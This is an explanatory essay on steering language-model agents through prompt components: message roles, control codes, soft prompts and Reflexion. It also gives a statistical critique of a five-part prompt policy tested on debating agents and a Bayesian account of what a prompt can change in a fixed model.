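# Prompts as policies: steering language-model agents through the parts of their prompts

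## What it means to treat a prompt as a policy

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software produces a reply by sampling from those probabilities repeatedly. The probabilities depend on the input text, or prompt, and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A developer can change the model's behaviour by changing either one, but changing the prompt is far easier. Some researchers treat the parts of the prompt as the adjustable settings of a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that determines what an agent does.

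### What the model receives at each turn

For each reply, the software around a chat agent gives the model a complete input, even though the agent looks like one continuing participant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, defines that input as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs that the model can call. The application assigns the roles. The term "system prompt" usually covers both system and developer messages, the text that a developer or operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave.

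For example, when a customer tells a dishwasher maker's AI support agent that their machine shows error E4, the software combines the system prompt, any house rules on format, the conversation so far and the new message. It may also search the manuals and add the closest passages. Alternatively, the model can request the search by generating a message addressed to the search tool. The software then runs the search, appends the result as a new message and calls the model again, repeating this until the model marks its turn as finished. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the maximum input length, the software cuts the history, preferring to keep the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed.

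A prompt component is any separable part of this input. Engineers at Anthropic call choosing the parts "context engineering", and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* stresses that this choice happens again every time the software calls the model.

The parts of a prompt differ in authority. OpenAI aims for system messages to outrank developer messages, and for developer messages to outrank user messages. Tool results and quoted documents carry no authority by default, and no message can override the "root" rules at the top. So "always cite the manual" should have a different effect in a developer message than in a retrieved web page. OpenAI conceded in the document that sets out this order that its production models did not yet fully follow it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values in October 2026.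 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice.

Retraining changes the weights instead. To fine-tune the support agent, the company would collect examples of good replies, and an optimiser would adjust the weights to make such replies more probable. The model might then cite the manual without an instruction to do so. But nobody could find the new behaviour by reading the weights, and removing it would mean restoring the old weights or training again.

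### Two places to put the prompt

OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning, *Key Concepts in RL*, gives the standard definitions. A state $s$ is a complete description of the world, and an observation is the part of it that the agent can see. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action, either deterministically, $a = \mu(s)$, or by sampling from a probability distribution, $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$. A parameterised policy, $\pi_\theta$, has adjustable values $\theta$ that change its behaviour. In a thermostat, for example, the room temperature is the state, switching the heater on or off is the action, and the dial setting is the parameter.

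There are two places to put a prompt in this scheme. In one reading the prompt is a parameter. The agent is the fixed model plus its prompt, and its action is the reply. Write $c$ for the text that the developer controls, $x$ for the conversation and $y$ for the reply, and the policy is

$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x),$$

or in words, p(reply | prompt, conversation). The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and $c$ does the job of the dial. The support agent with the rule "cite the manual" and the same agent without it are then two different policies that share one set of weights. Suppose the first cites the manual in 85 replies out of 100 and the second in 20 (invented figures). The effect of the rule is the difference between those two numbers.

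Treating a prompt as a policy means judging it by the replies that follow it. A prompt has no fixed strength, because the same sentence given to another model makes a different policy. The comparison with a dial is therefore loose. A thermostat has a scale, but we have no scale for measuring how far "cite the manual" is from "cite the manual where possible", or for finding an instruction halfway between them.

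In the other reading, the prompt is the action. *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026) takes this view in a five-part framework for debating agents. Its policy maps the current state to a finished prompt, $a = \pi(s)$, which the language model then executes, $o = \mathrm{LLM}(a)$. The paper treats the model as a capability that the agent calls, much like any other function. *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had already divided the work in a similar way. A planner picks the dialogue move, and a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, gets the model to carry it out.

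For the support agent, such a policy might add the "cite the manual" rule when the search finds a passage with a similarity score above 0.6, and leave it out otherwise. This threshold is the policy's parameter. The policy is a few lines of code that anyone can inspect, and it always produces the same prompt for the same state.

The drawback of that tidiness is that the reply is now a consequence of the action, so a developer can have perfect control over the prompts but very little over the citations. The word "execute" somewhat obscures this, because an interpreter runs a line of code the same way each time, whereas an instruction to a language model only shifts the probabilities of its replies.

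The readings fit together. Let $\varphi$ stand for the settings of the prompt-building rule, such as the threshold. Then

$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_\varphi(a \mid s)\, p_\theta(y \mid a).$$

The first factor is the chance that the rule builds prompt $a$, and the second is the chance that the model answers that prompt with $y$. If the rule always attaches the same text $c$ to the conversation, the sum has one term and reduces to the first reading. In the full sense, a prompt policy is the rule $\pi_\varphi$, which builds the prompt from the current situation and has settings $\varphi$ that someone can change. Changing $\varphi$ changes the prompt, but whether the replies then change in the intended way must be tested, because that depends on $p_\theta$, which the developer did not design.

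### From control codes to written memory

The idea of steering a model through a separate slot in its input predates chat agents. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, starting each training sequence with a label, called a control code, that marked its source or type. The model learned $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a text given its code, so a user could steer the output by choosing the code. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the reviews code.

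These are sample texts, so they show that a code can redirect the output without showing how reliably it does so. The codes also got their meaning from training, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. As *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) points out, models of this type are restricted to the codes in their data. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) ran into the limit when it used CTRL, with its roughly 50 codes, as a comparison: two of the seven test topics, military and space, had no matching code. (Keskar and colleagues did get some coherent text from combinations of codes that the training data lacked.)

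Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, made the prompt a literal parameter. Written prompts can use only the vectors the model already stores for its vocabulary. They instead put new vectors, called a "soft prompt", in front of the input and trained only those by gradient descent, keeping the model frozen. In their notation, the policy became $\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P;X])$, where $\theta_P$ belongs to the prompt alone. A soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters, compared with 11 billion in the largest model they tested. With that model, soft prompts matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but they fell short with smaller models.

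This is good evidence that the input alone can strongly influence a large fixed model, but weaker evidence that written prompts can do so. On the same benchmark, written prompts for the much larger GPT-3 scored 71.8, against 89.3 for the retrained 11-billion-parameter model, though this compares two different models. When Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's written prompts to their own models, they scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. Soft prompts also lose much of the appeal of written ones, because training them requires access to the model's internals and the researchers could not interpret what the vectors had learned, apart from some recognisable class labels. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, adds that soft prompts increase the computation needed for each run of the model.

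With Reflexion the adjustable part became ordinary prose again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe a policy as an agent's memory together with a choice of model weights. The agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it failed, a language model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The memory usually holds one to three notes, and the weights never change. A later paper, *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024), writes the policy out as

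$$\pi(a_t \mid I, c_{t-1}, o_t, rx^{\{1:e-1\}}),$$

where $I$ is the instructions, $c_{t-1}$ the record of the current attempt, $o_t$ the latest observation and $rx$ the notes from earlier attempts. The mechanics are humble. The Reflexion prompt in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) has a slot after the words "Here is your guidance", and the software pastes the old notes there.

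On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, the agent with notes completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while the same agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven. A second experiment, on 100 questions from the HotPotQA dataset, is more informative about prompts because Shinn and colleagues compared the notes with pasting in the record of the last attempt. The notes did better by 8 percentage points, so the gain did not come from more text alone. But a grader checked each answer against the correct one between attempts, and a support agent has no such grader. Shinn and colleagues list the reliance on self-evaluation and the lack of any formal guarantee of success as drawbacks.

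Researchers still build on the method. *ParamMem* (2026) adds a trained memory module alongside the written notes, while *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) keeps the written version and cites as its advantage that it needs little computation. Other researchers have automated the search for good wording.

### What prompt control saves and what it costs

The dishwasher company needs no training run, and its staff can read the rule they added and delete it if it goes wrong. They can also do this through a commercial interface that hides the weights, where editing the input may be the only control available.

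Once text is added to a prompt, the model has to process it on every call. Anthropic's engineers say a model has an "attention budget" because it relates every token in its input to every other. This makes $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens, so doubling the input quadruples the pairs. They report that recall from the input gets worse as it grows, to different degrees in different models. Anthropic therefore recommends starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions only for failures that appear in testing. This is sensible advice, but it moves much of the work into testing. A rule takes a minute to write, but finding out what it does takes a set of realistic conversations and a way to score the replies.

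A new model can also make the old prompt obsolete. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newer models. The old prompt included a rule against writing code comments by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. The new rule is to match the comment density and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, which suggests that most of the old text did little for the new models' coding scores, though other habits may have changed. Fine-tuning has the same problem, since a company that moves to a new base model has to train again.

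### Four tests of control

The claim that a prompt influences the agent is weak, because almost any prompt does. The table shows four more demanding tests applied to the support agent, again with invented figures.

| Test | Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Does any available prompt setting produce the wanted behaviour? | With the rule, 85 of 100 replies cite the manual. | Under every wording, citations stay at 20 of 100. |
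| Calibration | Does the strength of the behaviour match the strength requested? | The developer asks for citations in half of replies and gets 52 of 100. | The same request gives 95 of 100. |
| Independence | Does changing one component alter only the behaviour it was meant to alter? | Citations rise; tone and accuracy stay the same. | Citations rise, and the agent stops answering questions that the manual omits. |
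| Persistence | Does the effect hold over many turns, new inputs and other models? | The agent still cites at turn 40, for a new product and after a model upgrade. | Citations fade after ten turns. |

Let $B(c)$ be the share of replies that cite the manual under prompt $c$, averaged over some set of conversations. Reach means that some available $c$ brings $B(c)$ up to the target. Calibration means that a prompt $c_w$ specifying level $w$ gives $B(c_w) \approx w$ across a range of levels. This is stricter than order, because settings named "low", "medium" and "high" might produce citations in 80, 84 and 85 replies out of 100, which is the right order but nearly useless for adjusting how often the agent cites the manual. Independence needs a separate measure $B_j$ for each behaviour that should stay the same, so an experiment that scores only citations cannot test it. Persistence means that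 $B(c)$ holds steady when the length of the conversation, the kind of question or the weights $\theta$ change, and a prompt's effect can easily persist through one of these changes but not another.

The tests also differ in how much evidence they require. One successful prompt is enough to show reach for that model and those conversations. Ruling out reach requires an argument that covers every prompt the developer could write, because even after a hundred prompts fail, the next wording might work.

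## A five-part prompt policy tested on debating agents

Bo and colleagues built a prompt policy in this full sense and presented it in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Three language-model agents debate a public question, such as whether people should have more freedom to roam the countryside, and software rebuilds each agent's prompt in every round. The models stay fixed, and the software varies only the text around the question, following settings the researchers chose by hand.

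### The five parts

In the prompt for the agent that represents farmers, for example, the first part is a task and persona description, $T$, which gives the agent a concern for food security, a stable income and control over land. The second part is the dialogue history, $M$, which contains the recent part of a shared pool that all agents write to, so it is empty in round 1.

The third part is retrieved knowledge, $D$. Each agent has its own collection of documents, which the software cuts into chunks. A small separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have embeddings close together. The software adds to the prompt the three chunks closest to the debate question (in round 1) or to the dialogue so far (in later rounds). It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when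 they are at right angles.

With the debate question $Q$, these parts make up the state of agent $i$ in round $k$:

$$s_i^{(k)} = \{T_i,\ Q,\ \hat M^{(k)},\ \hat D_i^{(k)}\},$$

where the hats mark the portions that the software selected. The other two parts, the rule template $R$ and the component weights $W$, are the settings of the policy. They determine how the software turns the state into a prompt. At the end of a round all three replies join the pool, so a change to the farmer's prompt also reaches the other two agents through what the farmer writes.

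There are three rule templates. "None" adds nothing. "Light" tells the agent to answer the question first, give one or two pieces of evidence from $D$, respond to $M$ if necessary and stay within a sentence limit. "Struct" tells the agent to first extract points from the history under four headings (arguments for the goal, threats to it, unresolved conflicts, openings for cooperation), and then write at most three sentences, giving priority to citing $D$. Bo and colleagues describe the three as increasing degrees of constraint. But Struct also draws attention to cooperation, which is not in Light, so comparing the two means comparing different instructions as well as different amounts of structure.

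### Component weights that select a sentence

Each of $T$, $M$ and $D$ has a component weight between 0 and 2, separate from the model's trained weights. The software compares each component weight with two cut-offs, 0.85 and 1.25, and places one of three written instructions beside the matching part of the prompt. The model receives this instruction but not the number.

| Part | Low tier (below 0.85) | Middle tier | High tier (above 1.25) |
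|---|---|---|---|
| Persona $T$ | The role may stay implicit; concentrate on arguments | Reflect the role; give a position where appropriate | Open with the role's stance and priority, then justify them |
| History $M$ | No summary needed; no word-for-word repetition | Take recent discussion into account; avoid repeating it | Open with a short summary, then address unresolved points |
| Knowledge $D$ | Citing is optional | Preferably support key claims with retrieved passages | List at least two pieces of evidence before concluding |

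A knowledge weight of 1.3 therefore gives the same prompt as one of 1.9, while 1.24 and 1.26 give different prompts. Three parts with three tiers each make 27 combinations, and with three rule templates the scheme has at most 81 instruction settings. A knowledge weight of 0 leaves the retrieved passages in the prompt and only gives the agent permission to ignore them.

Some of the 81 settings give the agent conflicting instructions. Under Light with a low knowledge weight, the agent has one instruction to give evidence and another that makes evidence optional. Under Struct with high weights for both history and knowledge, it has to fit a summary, two pieces of evidence and a conclusion into three sentences. The scheme doesn't specify which instruction takes priority, so the outcome depends on the model.

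### How the weights change during a debate

In one version of the policy the component weights change from round to round. Bo and colleagues assume that an agent should lean on evidence early, to establish its stance, and on the history later, to engage with the others. So they use a trend:

$$w_M^{(k)} = \min\{w_M^{(0)} + 0.1k,\ 2.0\}, \qquad w_D^{(k)} = \max\{w_D^{(0)} - 0.1k,\ 0.5\}.$$

The persona weight stays constant. The software adds a correction to the trend, increasing $w_D$ by $\alpha$ if the agent's last reply used no evidence and increasing $w_M$ by $\alpha$ if the reply ignored the history. In the main run, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and all weights started at 1.0, which gives the following schedule.

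| Round | $w_M$, trend only | $w_D$, trend only | $w_D$ after a reply without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 (middle) | 0.9 (middle) | no earlier reply |
| 2 | 1.2 (middle) | 0.8 (low) | 1.0 (middle) |
| 3 | 1.3 (high) | 0.7 (low) | 0.9 (middle) |
| 4 | 1.4 (high) | 0.6 (low) | 0.8 (low) |
| 5 | 1.5 (high) | 0.5 (low) | 0.7 (low) |

The trend alone changes the instructions only twice in ten rounds. Knowledge drops to its low tier in round 2, and history rises to its high tier in round 3. The last column applies the formulas literally, computing each round's weight from the trend without carrying over earlier corrections. On that reading, a correction brings back the middle-tier instruction in rounds 2 and 3 and has no effect from round 4 on, however often the agent neglects its evidence. The instruction to list two pieces of evidence would never appear, even with the largest correction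 Bo and colleagues tried, 0.4, which would raise $w_D$ only to 1.2.

The code may work differently from the formulas, because Bo and colleagues plot the farmer's knowledge weight on an axis marked from 1.0 to 1.6, whereas the formulas would put it at 1.0 or lower from round 2 onwards. If the corrections accumulate, an agent that never cites anything reaches $0.5 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.3$ in round 5 and gets the high-tier instruction after all. The controller would then keep increasing the pressure on such an agent, whereas under the formulas it stops after three rounds.

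### The debates and the five measures

The experiments cover two scenarios. In the land scenario, a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative debate questions about land use. In the education scenario, a rural teacher, an urban parent and a policy maker debate school funding and exams. Each agent runs on a different model with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B or Mistral-7B). Each scenario has five questions, with five runs per question and ten rounds per run, which makes 25 dialogues and 750 replies for every setting. The documents come from government bodies, farming and conservation groups, the OECD and the World Bank. ChatGPT-5 summarised and supplemented them and wrote the roles.

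Bo and colleagues score every reply in five ways:

- Responsiveness is 1 if the reply addresses the most recent one, and 0 otherwise. A model judge decides.
- Rebuttal is 1 if the reply explicitly opposes the most recent one, again according to the judge.
- Evidence use is 1 if key phrases from the retrieved passages appear in the reply.
- Non-repetition is 1 minus the similarity to the agent's own previous reply. The similarity is either the overlap of the wording or the cosine of the embeddings, whichever is larger, with a penalty for repeated openings.
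- Stance shift is the cosine similarity between the reply and the persona description. Despite its name, a high value means that the agent has stayed close to its persona.

Llama3 serves as both the judge and one of the three debaters. Bo and colleagues report highly consistent results from three different judges but don't give the scores. In the adaptive runs, the judge's responsiveness and evidence scores trigger the corrections, which makes the judge part of the controller, although they state that it serves only for evaluation.

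Their ablation study, which removed $T$, $M$ and $D$ in every combination, shows a more serious problem. With all three gone, the agents received only the debate question and could not see each other's replies, yet the judge still scored them as addressing the latest reply 90% of the time. No setting in any of the tables scores higher, and 90% is apparently the maximum because the first of the ten rounds has nothing to respond to. The judge was probably rewarding the agents for staying on topic.

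The rebuttal measure has the same weakness. Agents with a persona but no history "rebutted" 34% of the replies they could not see, compared with 28% for agents with the full prompt. The measure seems to detect a clash between two positions, which is useful in a debate, but an agent can produce one without engaging with anyone.

The stance measure works only if embeddings capture which side a text is on. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, which tested how well embedding models find arguments for or against a claim. With the best of three models, before any special training, 39.7% of the results in one test were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Bo and colleagues used a different and much smaller model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A farmer agent that abandoned its position on land access would still write about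 farms and access, so its score might hardly change. Stance scores that stay between 0.47 and 0.51 under all rule templates therefore only weakly support the conclusion that the templates change style but not positions.

Evidence use is the most concrete measure, but agents scored above zero even with no retrieved passages in their prompts. These agents scored 0.09 in the education scenario, presumably through shared vocabulary, and only 0.02 in the land scenario.

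### What the rule templates changed

These are the averages with all component weights at 1.0.

| Measure | Land: None | Land: Light | Land: Struct | Education: None | Education: Light | Education: Struct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Rebuttal | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
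| Evidence use | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Stance | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Light nearly tripled evidence use in the land scenario, from 0.10 ± 0.29 to 0.28 ± 0.45 in the original tables. This increase is large compared with the uncertainty of the averages. The ± figures are much larger than that uncertainty because they show the standard deviation of single replies, as Bo and colleagues point out. A score that can only be 0 or 1 and averages $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.45 for $p = 0.28$ regardless of the number of replies. The uncertainty of the average is the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for such scores, which is 0.016 for 750 replies with the same $p$.

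That figure is too optimistic, though, since the formula assumes independent observations. The 30 replies in one dialogue share a history. If the farmer quotes a report in round 2, the others can pick up the phrase, and the farmer can repeat it in every later round and score each time. (Light made agents repeat themselves more on all ten questions, so part of its gain in evidence use may be the same citation coming round again.) The usual correction, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey statistics, is the design effect,

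$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1),$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With 30 replies per dialogue and an invented correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 6.8, so 750 replies carry about as much information as 110 independent ones. The correction can be large in practice too. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once the calculation took the grouping into account.

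With that invented correlation, the gain of 0.18 in evidence use is more than three times its standard error of about 0.05, so it is unlikely to be noise. The fall in land rebuttal under Struct, from 0.28 to 0.22, is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be noise. Even these corrected errors may be unreliable, because each setting has 25 dialogues and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for such methods. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that standard confidence intervals can fail on small samples, even when adjusted for grouping.

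Counting the questions on which a behaviour increased avoids most of this. Light raised evidence use on all ten questions. The smallest rise was from 0.37 to 0.41, on reliance on standardised exams, and the largest was from 0.10 to 0.50, on land planning for the next 50 years. If the template had no effect and evidence use were equally likely to rise or fall on each question, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. Struct also raised non-repetition on all ten questions. Prompt control therefore passes the test of reach for these two behaviours on these models.

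The claim about rebuttal has less support. Bo and colleagues write, even in the final version, that Light and Struct show the higher rebuttal rates, but in their own results Struct has the lowest rate in both scenarios, and it lowered rebuttal on seven of the ten questions. Light's rate is slightly above None's in one scenario and slightly below it in the other. The wording of Struct makes a fall plausible, since the agent has to look for openings for cooperation before it writes. The debate question affected rebuttal more than the template did. Without a template, rebuttal ranged from 0.00 on farmers' responsibilities for climate change to 0.43 on land planning.

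### Strength and side effects

To test the component weights, Bo and colleagues changed one weight at a time to 0.5 or 1.5 in the land scenario. These tests cover 21 of the 81 instruction settings. For each weight, the table gives the behaviour it should affect most directly.

| Weight and behaviour | Template | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: rebuttal | None | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
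| | Light | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| | Struct | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Knowledge: evidence use | None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| | Light | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| | Struct | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| History: responsiveness | None | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Light | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Struct | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The high persona weight raised rebuttal from 0.28 to 0.45 without a template, and on the climate question from none in 150 replies to 41%. An agent that has to open with its stance will contradict its neighbours more often. But the low setting gave slightly more rebuttal than the middle one under every template, so rebuttal did not increase consistently with persona weight.

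The knowledge weight works as intended only when no template is present. Without a template, the high-tier instruction tripled evidence use compared with the low and middle settings, which gave the same result, and raised it on all five questions. Under Light the relation reverses, and agents at the low setting, which were allowed to skip their evidence, used it most (0.39, against 0.28 at the middle and high settings). Bo and colleagues take this to mean that a template can enforce the use of evidence even when the weight is low. That would explain why evidence use did not fall, but not why it rose. The reversal may be noise, because it appeared on only three of the five questions. With or without the template, someone who wanted evidence in, say, 20% of replies could not get it by adjusting the weight. The weight is therefore not calibrated, as one might expect when a number only selects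 one of three sentences. Asking the model directly for a numerical level is a different method, tested in separate experiments.

Responsiveness barely changes with the history weight, but the measure gives agents the top score for answering text they cannot see, so this result is weak evidence about the weight's effect.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive schedule left the averages largely similar. A notable exception is evidence use without a template, which rose from 0.10 with fixed weights to 0.15, 0.17, 0.18 and 0.21 with corrections of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Switching between the low and middle instructions should not produce such a rise, because both gave 0.10 when fixed. The rise fits better with code that accumulates corrections until the high-tier instruction appears. In the same runs, rebuttal under Light was 0.39 with a correction of 0.2, but 0.24 or 0.25 with every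 smaller or larger correction. There is no obvious reason for 0.2 to be special, so an average in these experiments can apparently move by 0.14 through chance or some unreported difference between runs.

Side effects are common. Without a template, the high persona weight lowered evidence use from 0.10 to 0.05 and non-repetition from 0.43 to 0.26. The high knowledge weight had fewer side effects. It lowered non-repetition to 0.30 but left rebuttal, responsiveness and stance almost unchanged.

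The ablations show why independence is hard to get. These are the results for the land scenario without a template.

| Parts in the prompt | Rebuttal | Non-repetition | Evidence use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Persona | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Knowledge | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| History | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Persona and history | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Knowledge and history | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
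| Persona and knowledge | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The persona is the main source of conflict. The history is the main source of repetition, because agents that see their own earlier replies tend to repeat them. Retrieved knowledge leads agents to use evidence, but adding a persona cuts evidence use from 0.23 to 0.05, perhaps because the agent then argues from its role instead of its documents. Rebuttal follows the same pattern in the education scenario, at 0.46 with persona and knowledge and 0.02 with history and knowledge. Bo and colleagues report only the results for pairs in that scenario.

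Templates interact with the parts as well. Under Struct, agents with knowledge alone used evidence in 60% of replies, and adding the history reduced this to 25%. Bo and colleagues observe that the parts can partly offset one another. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to adjust a single behaviour, since the effect of one part depends on which others are present. Mapping such dependencies for the weights too requires a full factorial design, which tests every combination of settings.

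### Other models, other casts

Bo and colleagues repeated the land debates with the models in different roles. Light still raised evidence use in both new role assignments, from 0.06 to 0.42 in one and from 0.12 to 0.24 in the other. Its effect also held for four of the five agents in debates with two more farmers. But when Qwen3 played all three roles, evidence use rose only from 0.14 to 0.16, and Struct reduced it to 0.10.

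The paper attributes the duller all-Qwen3 debates to a lack of diversity among the models. Qwen3's tendencies could equally be the cause, and only debates with Llama3 or Mistral in every role could separate the two explanations. The results for single agents don't settle it. In the reshuffled casts, the Light sentence raised a Llama3 farmer from 0.08 to 0.74. With Qwen3, it had opposite effects in two roles, raising the community representative from 0.03 to 0.31 but lowering the conservationist from 0.10 to 0.04. The effects therefore persist only partly across models at best, and these are all small models by current standards.

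The experiments also don't show whether the effects would survive a rewording of the prompt, because each tier and template has only one version. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. They gave both players the same strategic persona and changed only its format, from plain prose to a descriptive bullet list. Cooperation fell by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but changed by only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. They ran each condition 30 times and counted each run, rather than each move, as one observation. If formatting alone can change behavior this much, some of the effects that Bo and colleagues attribute to a stronger persona may come from the particular sentence they wrote for it.

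Persistence over time looks somewhat better. Responsiveness stayed fairly steady over the ten rounds, though that measure may be of limited value. Non-repetition fell at first and then levelled off, and it stayed highest under Struct and lowest under Light. Evidence use fluctuated more, especially under Struct.

### A controller without a reward

One can object that this is not a policy in the useful sense of the word. In reinforcement learning, a policy has parameters so that an algorithm can adjust them to earn more reward. Bo and colleagues define no reward and optimise nothing. They wrote the nine tier instructions, picked the cut-offs and assumed that agents should move from evidence to history, so the result is a hand-written controller, closer to a thermostat with a timer than to a trained agent. In their introduction they name optimising communication strategies as an aim, but they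 don't attempt it in their experiments.

By the standard definition, though, even a thermostat follows a policy. Bo and colleagues also say that their approach differs from reinforcement learning. Their case is that a researcher running a social simulation wants to vary a factor with a clear meaning, such as how strongly people identify with their role, and see how the debate changes. A trained policy might steer the debate better, but its parameters would mean nothing to a social scientist. Bo and colleagues describe the language model in their framework as "a social actor with adjustable parameters".

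This is a reasonable goal, and a short readable instruction serves it better than a soft prompt would. But the labels are easier to interpret than the effects. If someone raises the "persona weight" to study role identity, the agents also cite less and repeat themselves more, and there is no way to tell which of these changes drives the rest of the debate.

A simulation also needs some comparison with people, but Bo and colleagues compare their agents only with each other. This is common in the field. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed such simulations and found that many studies rely entirely on subjective judgements of whether the agents seem believable. *DEBATE* (2025) provides a better check, with data from 2,788 people who discussed issues in groups of four and gave their private opinions before and after.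 Agents with only a role-playing prompt agreed with one another much faster than the people did. A higher persona weight might correct that, since it produces more conflict. But nobody can tell whether 28% or 45% is the more realistic rate of rebuttal without a record of real farmers and conservationists arguing about the same questions.

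## Theory: what a prompt can and cannot change in a fixed model

Failed prompts, however many, cannot show that a model is incapable of a behaviour. Showing that requires a mathematical account of what text can do to a fixed model. Researchers have worked out three such accounts in some detail. One treats the prompt as evidence, another as a temporary change to the weights, and the third as an input used to control a system. Most of the exact results are for models far simpler than the ones people use, so it also matters how much of each account applies to large language models.

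### Prompts as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from how a model learns to predict. Suppose every training sequence comes from some source, which they call a task. Training picks a task at random, generates a sequence from it, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts each next token a little better. Nobody tells the network which task it is facing. To predict well, it has to infer the task from the tokens so far, and the predictor with the lowest average error does this by Bayes' rule:

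$$\xi(x_n \mid x_{<n}) = \int P(x_n \mid x_{<n}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid x_{<n})\, d\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is a task, $x_{<n}$ is the tokens so far, and $P(\tau \mid x_{<n})$ is the posterior, the probability of each task given those tokens. The predictor averages the forecasts of all the tasks, and tasks that fit the tokens better count for more. A prompt supplies the first tokens, so it changes the predictor's forecasts by changing the posterior, without changing the model's weights. This is one explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to examples or instructions in its input.

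Their main example uses coins. Each training sequence is a series of flips of one coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the Bayesian predictor follows a rule that goes back to Laplace:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

Suppose someone wants this predictor to behave as if it faced a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails gives a forecast of 21/102, or about 0.206, and three more heads in a row raise it only to 0.229. With a prompt of one head in six flips, the forecast starts at 0.25 and the same three heads raise it to 0.455. Longer prompts can bring the forecast as close to 0.2 as desired, and they make it change less with each new flip. Genewein and colleagues show more generally that if the target is a single task covered in training, some written prompt makes the predictor nearly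 optimal for it.

Problems arise when the target is a mixture. Someone picks one of two coins with equal chance, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and uses it for every flip. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the best possible predictor therefore gives odds of 256 to 1 for the 80% coin and a 0.798 probability of heads on the next flip. The Laplace predictor gives only 0.667, because its posterior still covers every bias between 20% and 80%.

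No prompt can remove those biases, because the posterior has a single peak around the share of heads whatever flips the prompt contains, while the target has two separate peaks. A balanced prompt of 50 heads and 50 tails makes the forecast worse. It puts the peak at 0.5, where the target has no coin, and after the same 7 heads in 10 flips the forecast is 0.518.

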